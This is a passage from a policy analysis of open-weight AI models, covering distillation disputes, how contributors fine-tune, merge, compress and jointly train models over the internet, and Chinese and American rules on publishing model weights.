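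The commerce ministry had a point, because the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its own open model, Inkling, according to *America’s Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia notes that Thinking Machines could do this lawfully because K2.5 is open, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. This example rebuts the charge that distillation is inherently theft, but not the charge about fraudulent accounts.

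### How much distillation explains

The US official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert argues that distillation contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". He cites the new techniques in its design and its rankings of second and third on two independent indexes. He thinks Moonshot is solving many of the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic, with far fewer chips. His view calls for some caution because he builds open models and wants them to succeed. But according to Uren, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. Ball had little reason to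 play down distillation's role, since OpenAI had complained to Congress about DeepSeek's use of it.

The quantities support part of Lambert's view. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little text to build a base model, so a developer still has to collect trillions of tokens, find thousands of chips and know how to run them.

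But a thousandth of the text can provide far more than a thousandth of the benefit. Worked solutions to hard problems are rare on the web and expensive to commission from experts, and developers use them late in training, when a small amount of data can greatly change a model's behaviour. Lambert also wrote in July, before the three agencies made their claim about K3 and Fable. Settling the matter would require training a second K3 without any of Claude's answers, which only Moonshot could do.

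Whichever side is right, distillation alone is unlikely to let a developer overtake its rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a developer with less computing power to catch up: improve its own algorithms and data faster than its rivals, copy their innovations, or use their models' outputs. Only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking them. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that their own method could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. But foreign developers can weaken a release rule just by catching up sooner. If distillation helps them publish an equal model six months sooner, it shortens the replacement delay by six months.

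Distillation from a closed model is the only one of these channels that the developer can still block once the model is in use. Anthropic can close suspicious accounts, and in June a presidential memorandum told US agencies to partner with companies to protect their models from malicious distillation. Lawsuits are less promising. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin Global that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to sue over. Beijing could order its developers to stop, but its documents encourage distillation in general as a cheap way to bring AI into factories. If the teacher model is open, nobody can block distillation from it.

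### Does openness loosen the hold?

Local know-how gives open-weight developers less reason to stay in a country each time they publish a paper or model, because publishing makes some of that know-how available to everyone. The companies with the most exclusive know-how are probably closed ones such as Anthropic, which don't want to publish their leading models anyway. A release rule is meant to restrain open-weight developers, which have already given away more of what they know.

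How much the spread of knowledge weakens a cluster depends on how fast developers there discover new techniques. Suppose they discover ten useful techniques a month, and outsiders take eight months to learn each one. At any moment the insiders know 10 × 8, or 80, techniques that outsiders don't. If openness cuts the delay to four months, the number falls to 40, and companies have less reason to stay in the cluster. If AI tools also double the rate of discovery, it returns to 80. Lambert thinks K3 cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models, or between closed and open ones, from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. That suggests outsiders are learning faster, though the gap also reflects chips and money.

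Publishing probably weakens a government's hold on developers but does not end it. Moonshot publishes its equations and finished models but keeps its data recipes, its failed experiments and a team that has learned to work together. These are the hardest things to move, and Moonshot needs them to build its next model. Customers, capital and chips also keep developers in place, and publishing weights does little to change that.

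Openness makes it much harder for a government to be the only source of a model. The United States and China have each kept some know-how at home, but not enough to stop the other from building strong models. Even if the US government had kept every American developer in the country, Moonshot would still have had Gated DeltaNet, because the method was published.

The European Union has a weaker hold on its AI researchers than the United States or China. According to Carnegie, Europe keeps 60 percent of the leading researchers who take their first degrees there, compared with 69 percent for China and 89 percent for the United States. European engineers can read the same papers and download the same weights as everyone else, so they can keep up without a large cluster at home. But they would also give up less local know-how by leaving, so they would have less reason to stay if Europe adopted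 a strict rule on releases.

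## What contributors can build without a large developer

An engineer in Lisbon or Lagos can read the paper on Gated DeltaNet and download Qwen without asking any government. How much a rule that binds only large developers would miss depends on what she can then build, alone or with others. She can modify someone else's published model, join an organised project that trains a model on one large computer, or link her own machine with other people's to train a new model over the internet.

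### Modifying a published model

Most contributors modify existing models because it costs little. Suppose someone wants to adapt a model with 8 billion parameters to draft letters for a tax office, and has 100 million tokens of old letters to train it on. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A single Nvidia H100 chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in a little over three hours. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, the run costs $10. Cleaning up the letters and repeating failed attempts will cost more.

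Many people save memory by leaving the original weights alone and training a small correction to them, a method called low-rank adaptation. For each table of weights W, they learn two thin tables, B and A, and use

W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the correction holds 131,072 numbers, less than 1 percent as many. People often share just the correction, a small file that does nothing without the original model.

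Merging needs no training at all. In its simplest form, a contributor takes two models with weights θ₁ and θ₂ and calculates a weighted average:

θ_new = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Someone with one model that is good at mathematics and another that is good at Japanese might get a model that is fairly good at both by averaging their weights, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary computer with enough memory. This usually works only if both models descend from the same base model. Two networks trained separately from random starting weights store the same skill in different places, so averaging them produces a useless model.

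To compress a model, contributors divide the weights into small groups, choose a scale s for each group, and replace every weight w with a whole number q between −8 and 7, so that w is roughly s × q. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.0713 becomes 4, which represents 0.08. Each weight then takes 4 bits instead of 16, and the model usually gets slightly worse. Compressing a small model takes minutes.

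These methods explain how Qwen alone could have more than 170,000 derivatives by November 2026. That count is a poor measure of how many different models people have built, because contributors often upload the same model at several levels of compression. It is also a poor measure of danger, though modifying a model can remove its safeguards.

All of these derivatives depend on training that somebody else paid for. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, 150,000 times as many as in the tax-office example. The chip that adapted the model in three hours would need about 57 years to train it from scratch. Even that leaves out most of the cost. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use evidence from the stock market listings of MiniMax and Z.ai to describe how companies use most of their research computing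 on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release.

If developers stopped publishing base models, contributors could keep improving the ones already released, though how far is uncertain. Further training can do much more than change a model's style, as DeepSeek showed when it trained Llama to reason. But a contributor who wants a larger model, or one trained on much more text, eventually needs a new base model.

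### Many contributors, one computer

In 2022 BigScience, a volunteer research workshop that Hugging Face helped to organise, trained and published a large base model called BLOOM. The model had 176 billion parameters and could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. By BigScience's count, more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries and 250 institutions took part. They collected text, designed and tested the model, and debated its licence.

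BigScience trained BLOOM on a single publicly funded supercomputer, Jean Zay, near Paris. France's public research bodies granted the computing time, which the project valued at €3 million, and the final run used 384 chips for 117 days. The French government could have stopped the project by withdrawing the computer. If the governments of the other 70 or so countries had told their researchers to stop, BLOOM would probably still have come out, perhaps with worse coverage of some languages.

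BigScience also tried to let people run a large model without such a machine. Its *Petals* system lets a user load part of the model on a home graphics card and join a network of people who serve the other parts. It produces up to six tokens a second from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. That is fast enough for a chat, but the users are still running a model that Meta trained.

BLOOM's closest counterpart today is Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford University in 2024. Its history shows how much volunteers can do with borrowed machines. Google gave the project free access to some of its chips. The first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or beat Llama 3.1 of the same size on 16 of 19 tests. The next model, with 32 billion, nearly failed. Training kept becoming unstable, Google could take back the chips at any time, and Marin had one full-time employee to look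 after the run. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the team had "more or less exhausted" what one person and borrowed infrastructure could accomplish.

Open Athena, an American non-profit, then took Marin on and increased its full-time staff from one to ten. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori, gave it computing power on Nvidia chips at the cloud company CoreWeave. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena announced that this computing power was being used to train a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of which are used for any one token. Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the team finished the main training on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens.

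That training run took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the parameters in use. The same calculation gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek's V3, one of the strongest open models of December 2024. So ten employees with a rich donor can now train a model using about three quarters as much compute as one that made headlines two years earlier.

Marin also publishes what commercial developers withhold, including its data recipe, code, training logs and experiments. Moonshot shares equations and weights, whereas Marin's records also let someone repeating a run look up why the team made each choice. This removes some of the advantage developers get from tacit knowledge. Contributors still need chips, however, and some ingredients are scarce even for Marin. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, complains that there is very little good public data for reinforcement learning, the stage in which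 a model learns from attempts at tasks that a computer can score. Other new laboratories buy such data privately. He estimates that Marin's 67-billion-parameter model, released in October, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

A national government would have little trouble finding the people, money and chips behind Marin. Its full-time engineers work for one American non-profit, one American foundation funds it, and an American company runs its chips. Anyone in the world can suggest a change to the code, but the US government could easily stop Marin's next large training run.

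### Where contributors live

Open-source programmers can work from anywhere, so they are a good test of whether people cluster when they don't have to. *The Geography of Open Source Software* (Wachs, Nitecki and colleagues, 2022) located more than half a million people who were active contributors to GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, in early 2021. More contributors lived in Asia, Latin America and eastern Europe than in 2010. Within countries, however, they were concentrated in a few regions, more than jobs in high-tech industries were.

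In the European Union, differences in economic and social development could explain at most half of the variation between regions. Wachs and colleagues take this to mean that many clusters have local origins, perhaps in a university course or an enthusiastic group of friends.

Online collaboration hasn't made programmers indifferent to where they live. For a ministry, though, how programmers are spread across countries matters more than how they cluster within them, and that spread has been widening. A government also has less leverage over a cluster of volunteers than over a cluster of companies. A programmer in Berlin can enjoy the company of other programmers in the city while spending her evenings on an American project that no German organisation controls.

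Most people on GitHub write ordinary software, and the skills needed to train a large model are much rarer. People who build base models are probably more clustered than the programmers Wachs and colleagues studied, while people who merge and compress models may be about as scattered as those programmers.

### Why the internet is slow for training

BLOOM and Marin needed a government or a donor because training normally takes place in one building, so that the chips can communicate. At each training step, the chips process some text and compute how to adjust every parameter. If twenty people each train a copy of a model on different text, they have to average their adjustments, or they will end up with twenty different models.

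Ten billion parameters at two bytes each come to 20 gigabytes, which take 1,600 seconds to send at 100 megabits a second. A data centre's internal network does this in a small fraction of the time. Home connections are far too slow for larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, and participants who can upload 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training needs some 235,000 exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

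In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way round this, called DiLoCo. Participants start from the same weights, θ, and each trains alone for many steps. Participant r ends up with slightly different weights, θᵣ. Only then do they compare notes:

θ_new = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵣ)

If α is 1, the new model is the average of everyone's copies. The participants start again from the new model. If they exchange every 500 steps, the 1,600 seconds come to 3.2 seconds a step. Douillard and colleagues found that the resulting model was only slightly worse.

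The loss grows with the number of participants. Epoch AI cites a later study in which eight participants needed 1.5 times as much computing power as one to reach the same result. If each further eightfold increase multiplies the requirement by 1.5 again, 10,000 participants (about 8^4.4) would need 1.5^4.4, or about six times as much as one. Nobody has tried this with anything like 10,000 participants.

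Participants can also send less at each exchange. Covenant AI, a company that organises training over the internet, did both. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how its software divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each. It uses 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 for its position in the block, so a block takes 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant stores the changes it didn't send and adds them to the next round, so small changes in the same direction add up and are eventually sent.

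That leaves about 2 gigabytes to upload per round for Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model. Lidin and colleagues report that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. The 70 seconds look optimistic, since uploading 2 gigabytes at the stated limit of 110 megabits a second takes more than two minutes, though the limit may have applied to each chip separately. Even if each exchange had taken ten minutes, the chips would have been working two thirds of the time.

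Both of these methods require every participant to hold a copy of the whole model, which rules out home computers once the model is large. Pluralis Research, another company, instead gives each participant a few layers. One machine runs the text through its layers and passes the result to a machine that holds the next ones. The machines have to send data constantly, so Pluralis compresses it about a hundredfold. Data transfer shrinks relative to calculation as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data sent but quadruples the calculation.

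Reinforcement learning is the part of training that strangers can most easily share over the internet. A participant downloads a recent copy of the model, has it attempt thousands of problems, and sends back only the text of the attempts. It makes little difference if the copy is a few versions old. In 2025 the American company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2. But it started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba had published. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) cites later tests suggesting that INTELLECT-2 was no better than QwQ-32B and possibly worse. Distributed reinforcement learning therefore tends to start with a large developer's model.

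### The largest pooled runs

Prime Intellect had already trained a base model from scratch in late 2024. INTELLECT-1 had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using at most 14 sites and 112 H100 chips at a time. Epoch AI estimates that it performed about as well as a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained with a similar amount of computing. Nous Research followed with Consilience, which had 40 billion parameters. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, the version from its first run scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would get on a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. Both companies chose who could take part in the training.

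Covenant-72B, reported in March 2026, is a language model trained by strangers who connected over the internet. Anyone could join, and at least 70 participants did over the whole run, though no more than 20 had their work counted in any one round. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, just above the 65.6 percent of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. It did slightly worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, having trained on about half as much text. These results are a real achievement for such a group, but Llama 2 was released in July 2023, more than two and a half years earlier.

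Anyone could join the run if they had a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. People lent these machines because they were paid through Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards participants. Software tested whether each person's update improved the model. If an update helped no more on the text assigned to that person than on other text, the software gave them a bad score, because they had probably copied someone else's work.

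Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Pluralis trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 330 machines contributed by outsiders. Most of the machines had graphics cards sold for gaming or professional workstations. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Agora* that the run got 63 percent as much training out of the available computing power as a cluster of H100 chips would. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

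The contributors used fairly ordinary graphics cards, but many of their machines were probably servers. Half of the machines had at least 504 gigabytes of memory, about sixteen times as much as a well-equipped laptop. There were also few contributors. Pluralis recorded 3.3 million requests to join, but these came from only 612 internet addresses, whose software sent requests repeatedly. It admitted 208 of them and never had room for more than about 60 outside machines at once.

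Pluralis itself supplied much of the computing power. Avraham and colleagues report that it ran 8 machines for the first part of the model, 16 for the last, and 4 for each of the five parts in between. In total, Pluralis supplied 44 machines, compared with about 60 from outsiders.

### How far behind the frontier

The following table compares these runs with Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The FLOP figures for all models except Grok 4 and Pluralis-8B come from the rule of six operations per active parameter per token.

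| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | How many times larger Grok 4's run was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1,300 |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | 16,000 |
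| Marin 535B (2026) | 23 billion in use | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 200 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier training runs used about a thousand times as much computing as the largest pooled runs. The gap based on known runs was about the same in September 2026, when Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true gap is probably wider, because leading developers no longer say how much computing they use. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, as they have since 2020, the largest in late 2026 would use about ten times as much computing as Grok 4 and 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

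Pooled runs had been growing faster than that, by about twentyfold a year since 2020. At those rates, the gap to the frontier shrinks fourfold each year, and Epoch AI calculated that closing it would take five and a half years. It thought this growth could last another three to six years, but the runs in the table already fall short of that pace. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience. Pluralis's run was smaller still, though Pluralis was testing weak hardware and wasn't trying to set a record.

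The main obstacle is finding enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far was Folding@home, in which people lent their computers to simulate proteins, many of them in the first months of the Covid pandemic. At its peak it could do 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) uses an estimate of that peak half as high, and finds Folding@home less than a hundredth as powerful as the chips Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Long, who founded Pluralis, concludes that goodwill alone won't be enough and that participants will need a share in the model's earnings.

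Paying people to contribute hardware has gathered far more of it than relying on volunteers. Epoch AI values the machines behind Bitcoin at around $30 billion. Those machines can't train AI models, but the same amount spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, owners of AI chips have other ways to earn money from them, and the big companies keep building data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Prime Intellect, which did much to start pooled training, trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster, starting from a base model by Z.ai. The Information's *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference* now describes it as a "neocloud", a company that rents out AI chips, and reports that investors valued it at $1 billion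 in July.

The distance to the frontier may be the wrong measure for a rule on open models, because contributors who lost their supply of base models would want to replace Qwen or DeepSeek, which were trained with much less computing than Grok 4. Covenant-72B used about a seventh as much computing as DeepSeek's V3. A network the size of Folding@home could, on paper, carry out six V3-sized training runs every hundred days. Open models have improved since V3, and Covenant-72B trails DeepSeek by more in exam scores than in computing, presumably because DeepSeek had better data and a better design. But a well-funded group could still close the sevenfold gap in computing.

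Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to stay ahead, because they can adopt any useful technique the pooled projects invent and still have more chips. They are probably right about the frontier, but contributors could still produce decent base models two or three years late, which would limit the replacement delay even if every large developer stopped publishing.

### Who is in charge of a pooled run

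Writers often use "decentralised training" for two different situations, and the difference determines whether a government has anyone to contact. Kryś and colleagues call it distributed training when one organisation coordinates a run across several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way. They reserve "decentralised training" for runs in which many independent owners contribute their machines without central coordination.

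A company remains just as responsible for a training run when it spreads the run over many sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a run that would draw 10 gigawatts from spare capacity near 23 gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The run would cross many local boundaries, but one company would sign the contracts. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for frontier models, even counting all their sites together. A ministry that can regulate those companies when each uses a single site can still do so if they spread their training over many.

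A model with many owners might have no responsible party. Suppose 500 people in 40 countries train a model with software that nobody controls, and each keeps a copy. A government could give orders to the dozen or so participants in its territory, but the others would continue without them. No one could halt such a model alone, which Long calls the "no-off problem". He still thinks this kind of training would reduce risk overall, because it would be more transparent and leave less power with a few companies.

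No project had reached that point when Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025, and the 2026 runs still had somebody in charge. Covenant AI let strangers join, but its staff chose the model's design and the training text. They also changed the learning schedule during the run, first because fewer people took part than expected and later because progress had slowed. Participants exchanged updates through storage from Cloudflare, an American company.

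Pluralis kept tighter control, though it described its run as "permissionless". Its software checked every machine before admitting it, assigned it a part of the model to work on, and issued it a pass that expired unless Pluralis renewed it. Outsiders never ran the first or last part of the model, so Pluralis could have ended the training at any time by switching off its own machines. Pluralis also had machines working on every part, so it held the full weights. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has them, but that was true only of the outsiders.

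These central functions are needed to keep out broken and malicious machines, spread the work evenly and notice when training goes wrong. Covenant AI needed less supervision partly because each participant had a powerful server, while Pluralis accepted weaker machines and had to manage them closely. A run that used home computers and had no organiser would have to cope with weaker machines and also do without that close management.

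If Pluralis succeeds, its model may not be open-weight. Long argues that contributors won't pay for the computing unless they own a share of something valuable, and that a model anyone can copy earns its owners very little. He wants to split the weights among participants so that nobody can assemble a full copy, and to let people use the model only through the network. The model would then have no single owner and no published weights, so a government rule on releasing weights wouldn't cover it.

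## National rules on releasing model weights

About a dozen companies still produce the strongest open models, so a government that wants to control a release can identify and contact the developer. China now requires its developers to register with a ministry before they publish certain models. The United States lets its developers publish freely, although in June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two closed models. The European Union lets anyone publish but imposes duties, some of which it waives for open models.

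### Announcement No. 48

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. It includes a draft list of additions to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft is not in force, but from the day of the announcement until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies before exporting them. Some headlines did not distinguish between the proposed controls and the registration requirement. The title of 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) describes the exports as restricted or banned, although China had only proposed this.

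Officials had been working on the draft since the first half of the year, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions told Yuyuan Tantian that officials kept changing the technical criteria to match the industry's progress and adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

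The draft covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI and the rest solar power and biomedicine. It would restrict exports of some large models because of their training data, regardless of the models' size. It would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data", which the Data Security Law of 2021 defines as data bearing on national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests, and require a licence for those trained on the broader category of "important data".

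Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine 南风窗, also gives the criteria for a model's core technology. A developer would need a licence if any one of these were true:

1. Training the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The model has at least two trillion parameters.
3. Its capabilities put it in the global top ten.

These tests pick out different models. Anyone who opens the files can count the parameters, but a developer can stay under the limit by building a slightly smaller model. Training compute is a better measure of the effort behind a model, but outsiders can only estimate it. The ranking test is the hardest to plan for, because the result depends on who compiles the ranking and changes whenever a rival publishes a better model. A model could be in the top ten when its developer finishes training and eleventh by its release. Even so, the ministry's spokesperson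 said that exporters must judge for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than two trillion parameters (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Associated Press). Rong adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 to this group. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but Rong ranks it in the top ten, which would be enough.

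Most of these models still fall outside the draft, because it excludes technology that is already public. DeepSeek published V4-Pro's full weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Rong expects the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to be excluded for the same reason, but not ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

This exclusion covers only weights that have already been published. When Moonshot finishes its next model, the weights won't be public, so publishing them would count as an export. It's less clear whether the exclusion covers a new version of a published model. Anyone can already download K3, but if a company in Shanghai fine-tunes it, nobody outside the company has the new weights, which still contain 2.8 trillion parameters.

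### Five ways abroad

Publishing weights is one of several ways a Chinese developer can reach foreign users. The spokesperson explained that what matters is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. For a model that meets one of the three criteria, the draft would work like this:

| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a connection for other people's software | No licence |
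| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, with automatic approval possible |
| By publishing the weights | Licence, with automatic approval |
| On a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The rules in the last two rows are oddly stricter for private transfers than for publication. Suppose a German bank wants to run an unpublished Chinese model on its own machines. The developer would need an ordinary licence to give the bank a private copy. If the developer published the weights instead, it would get its licence automatically, and anyone, including the bank, could download them. A government mainly concerned with keeping weights inside China would restrict publication more than private transfers.

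An ordinary licence would also suit open releases badly. Under China's regulations on technology trade, officials have 30 working days to decide on an application. The exporter then signs a contract with the recipient and submits it for the final licence. Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face has no contract to submit, because anyone can download the model.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

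The duty already in force applies when someone transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or sells it or control over it to a foreign party. The ministry can add other situations by notice. Publishing weights under an open licence plausibly counts as licensing them for use abroad, since it permits anyone abroad to use them.

DeepSeek and MiniMax seem to have read it that way. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, both had registered and completed their open releases and overseas licensing, according to Yuyuan Tantian. 第一财经's *MINIMAX* (2026) reported the next day that MiniMax had told the Hong Kong stock exchange its registration covered several models, including some not yet released.

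The speed is reassuring for developers, but it reveals little about how the ministry will handle licences. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), another ChinaTechNews report, calls the registrations an "approval", but the announcement describes only a form on which exporters state who they are, who will receive the technology, where it's going, what it's for and how much money they expect to make. The announcement mentions no decision by the ministry, so a company that registers promptly hasn't passed a review.

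The form is also designed for sales to a specific buyer. A developer that publishes weights can't name the recipients or say where they live. If the ministry wants to learn where Chinese models go, it will get plenty of information from the form about private deals but almost none about downloads.

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the registration requirement was in force. Yuyuan Tantian had named only DeepSeek and MiniMax. But the announcement doesn't require anyone to disclose a registration, so Moonshot may have registered without saying so or decided that it didn't have to.

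The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November. The announcement sets no date for the final catalogue, and the registration duty remains in force until the final version takes effect.

### How automatic an automatic licence is

The spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitating measures", with approval almost as soon as the company files. Caixin interprets this as a benefit for future open releases. If the process works as described, developers would face a few hours of paperwork, far too little to make them consider moving abroad.

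Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the same document as a warning from Beijing that it can shut off the flow of open models, though she argues it isn't doing so now. Even with automatic licensing, developers have to apply before publishing, and officials can refuse a licence however many they have already granted. The ministry has also promised to adjust the catalogue as technology changes. It spoke of removing outdated technologies, but it can add conditions by the same procedure.

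Both readings could be right, but for different years. Webster points out that in a July speech, President Xi Jinping called both for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also commits the state to giving equal weight to development and security. The government can pursue both aims with a licence that officials normally grant at once but can stop granting.

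The draft is harder to apply to an open model that is very good at hacking. It would ban exports of technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. Those phrases most naturally describe specialised tools, but a strong general-purpose model can write malicious code too, and officials could argue that publishing it exports the banned capability. A company can't get any kind of licence for a banned export. If Beijing ever wants to stop a particular release without changing its stated support for openness, it will probably use this argument.

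The lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that they now most wanted clearer operating guidance. The request is fair because whether a model is classed as restricted or prohibited determines whether a company can publish it at all.

### The American exemption for published weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department published a rule on "AI diffusion" that divided the world into three tiers, according to the newsletter AI Central. The rule covered advanced chips and, for the first time, some model weights. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies.

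The rule exempted published weights. Commerce judged that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. Its general export regulations already excluded most technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, and the new rule kept that exclusion.

Commerce also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because restricting a model's weights achieves little when anyone can download a better model. American controls would therefore have depended on what developers in Hangzhou and Beijing released. Each time a Chinese developer released an open model stronger than any before it, some American closed models would have dropped out of the licensing system.

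None of this took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the controls on weights, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American developers to publish open models.

Even without the rule, the Commerce Department could move to restrict published weights if the government wanted it to. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce control exports of software and technology for national security reasons, and exempts it from most of the usual procedure for making regulations, so it could act within days. The main obstacle is the exclusion for published information, but Commerce can change that because it is in the department's own regulations.

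The Commerce Department has kept published files under export control before. Since 2020, files that a 3D printer can turn into working gun parts have remained controlled even after somebody posts them online. The exception covers only files ready for a machine to use. Model weights are also ready for a machine to use, so Commerce could write a similar exception for them.

Some members of Congress thought the existing law wasn't clear enough, so in 2024 they introduced the ENFORCE Act to spell out the Commerce Department's authority over AI systems. Congress didn't pass it that year. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act looks less promising. It lets the President block many foreign transactions, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it, and a developer would certainly argue that weights qualify.

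American law therefore seems to allow a rule on releasing model weights, though it does not currently include one. A new rule would probably survive a challenge to the Commerce Department's authority more easily than a challenge on free speech grounds.

### The June order

The American government has much more control over closed models than over open-weight ones. In early June 2026, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking capabilities, according to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD. On 22 June, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin published in Shenzhen, described the order as a ban on foreign parties using two AI models.

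The order was aimed at foreign users, but it led to a worldwide shutdown of the two models. An internet service can block addresses in other countries, but it can't easily tell whether someone in Chicago is a foreign national, or whether an American company is passing the answers to an office in Dubai, so the safest way to comply quickly is to turn the model off.

Commerce then lifted the order, and the Shenzhen bulletin reported the revocation on 6 July. Within about a month, the government had stopped people worldwide from using two models and allowed them to start again.

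Officials could do neither with an open model. A similar order covering gpt-oss-120b could make OpenAI switch off any service it ran, but it could not disable the copies people had downloaded. The order would most affect people who relied on OpenAI to run the model for them, and they are the easiest users to monitor.

Washington and Beijing also chose to control different things. The June order stopped foreigners from using a model on servers that its developer controlled, which the Chinese draft specifically allows. Chinese officials would instead require a licence to publish weights, which American officials don't require. FDD nonetheless presents the Chinese plan as an imitation, noting a Reuters report from 7 July that Beijing was considering export controls of its own. The similarity is that both governments are worried about hacking.

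### Are weights speech?

An American developer who faced a release rule would probably argue in court that the First Amendment protects publishing weights as speech.

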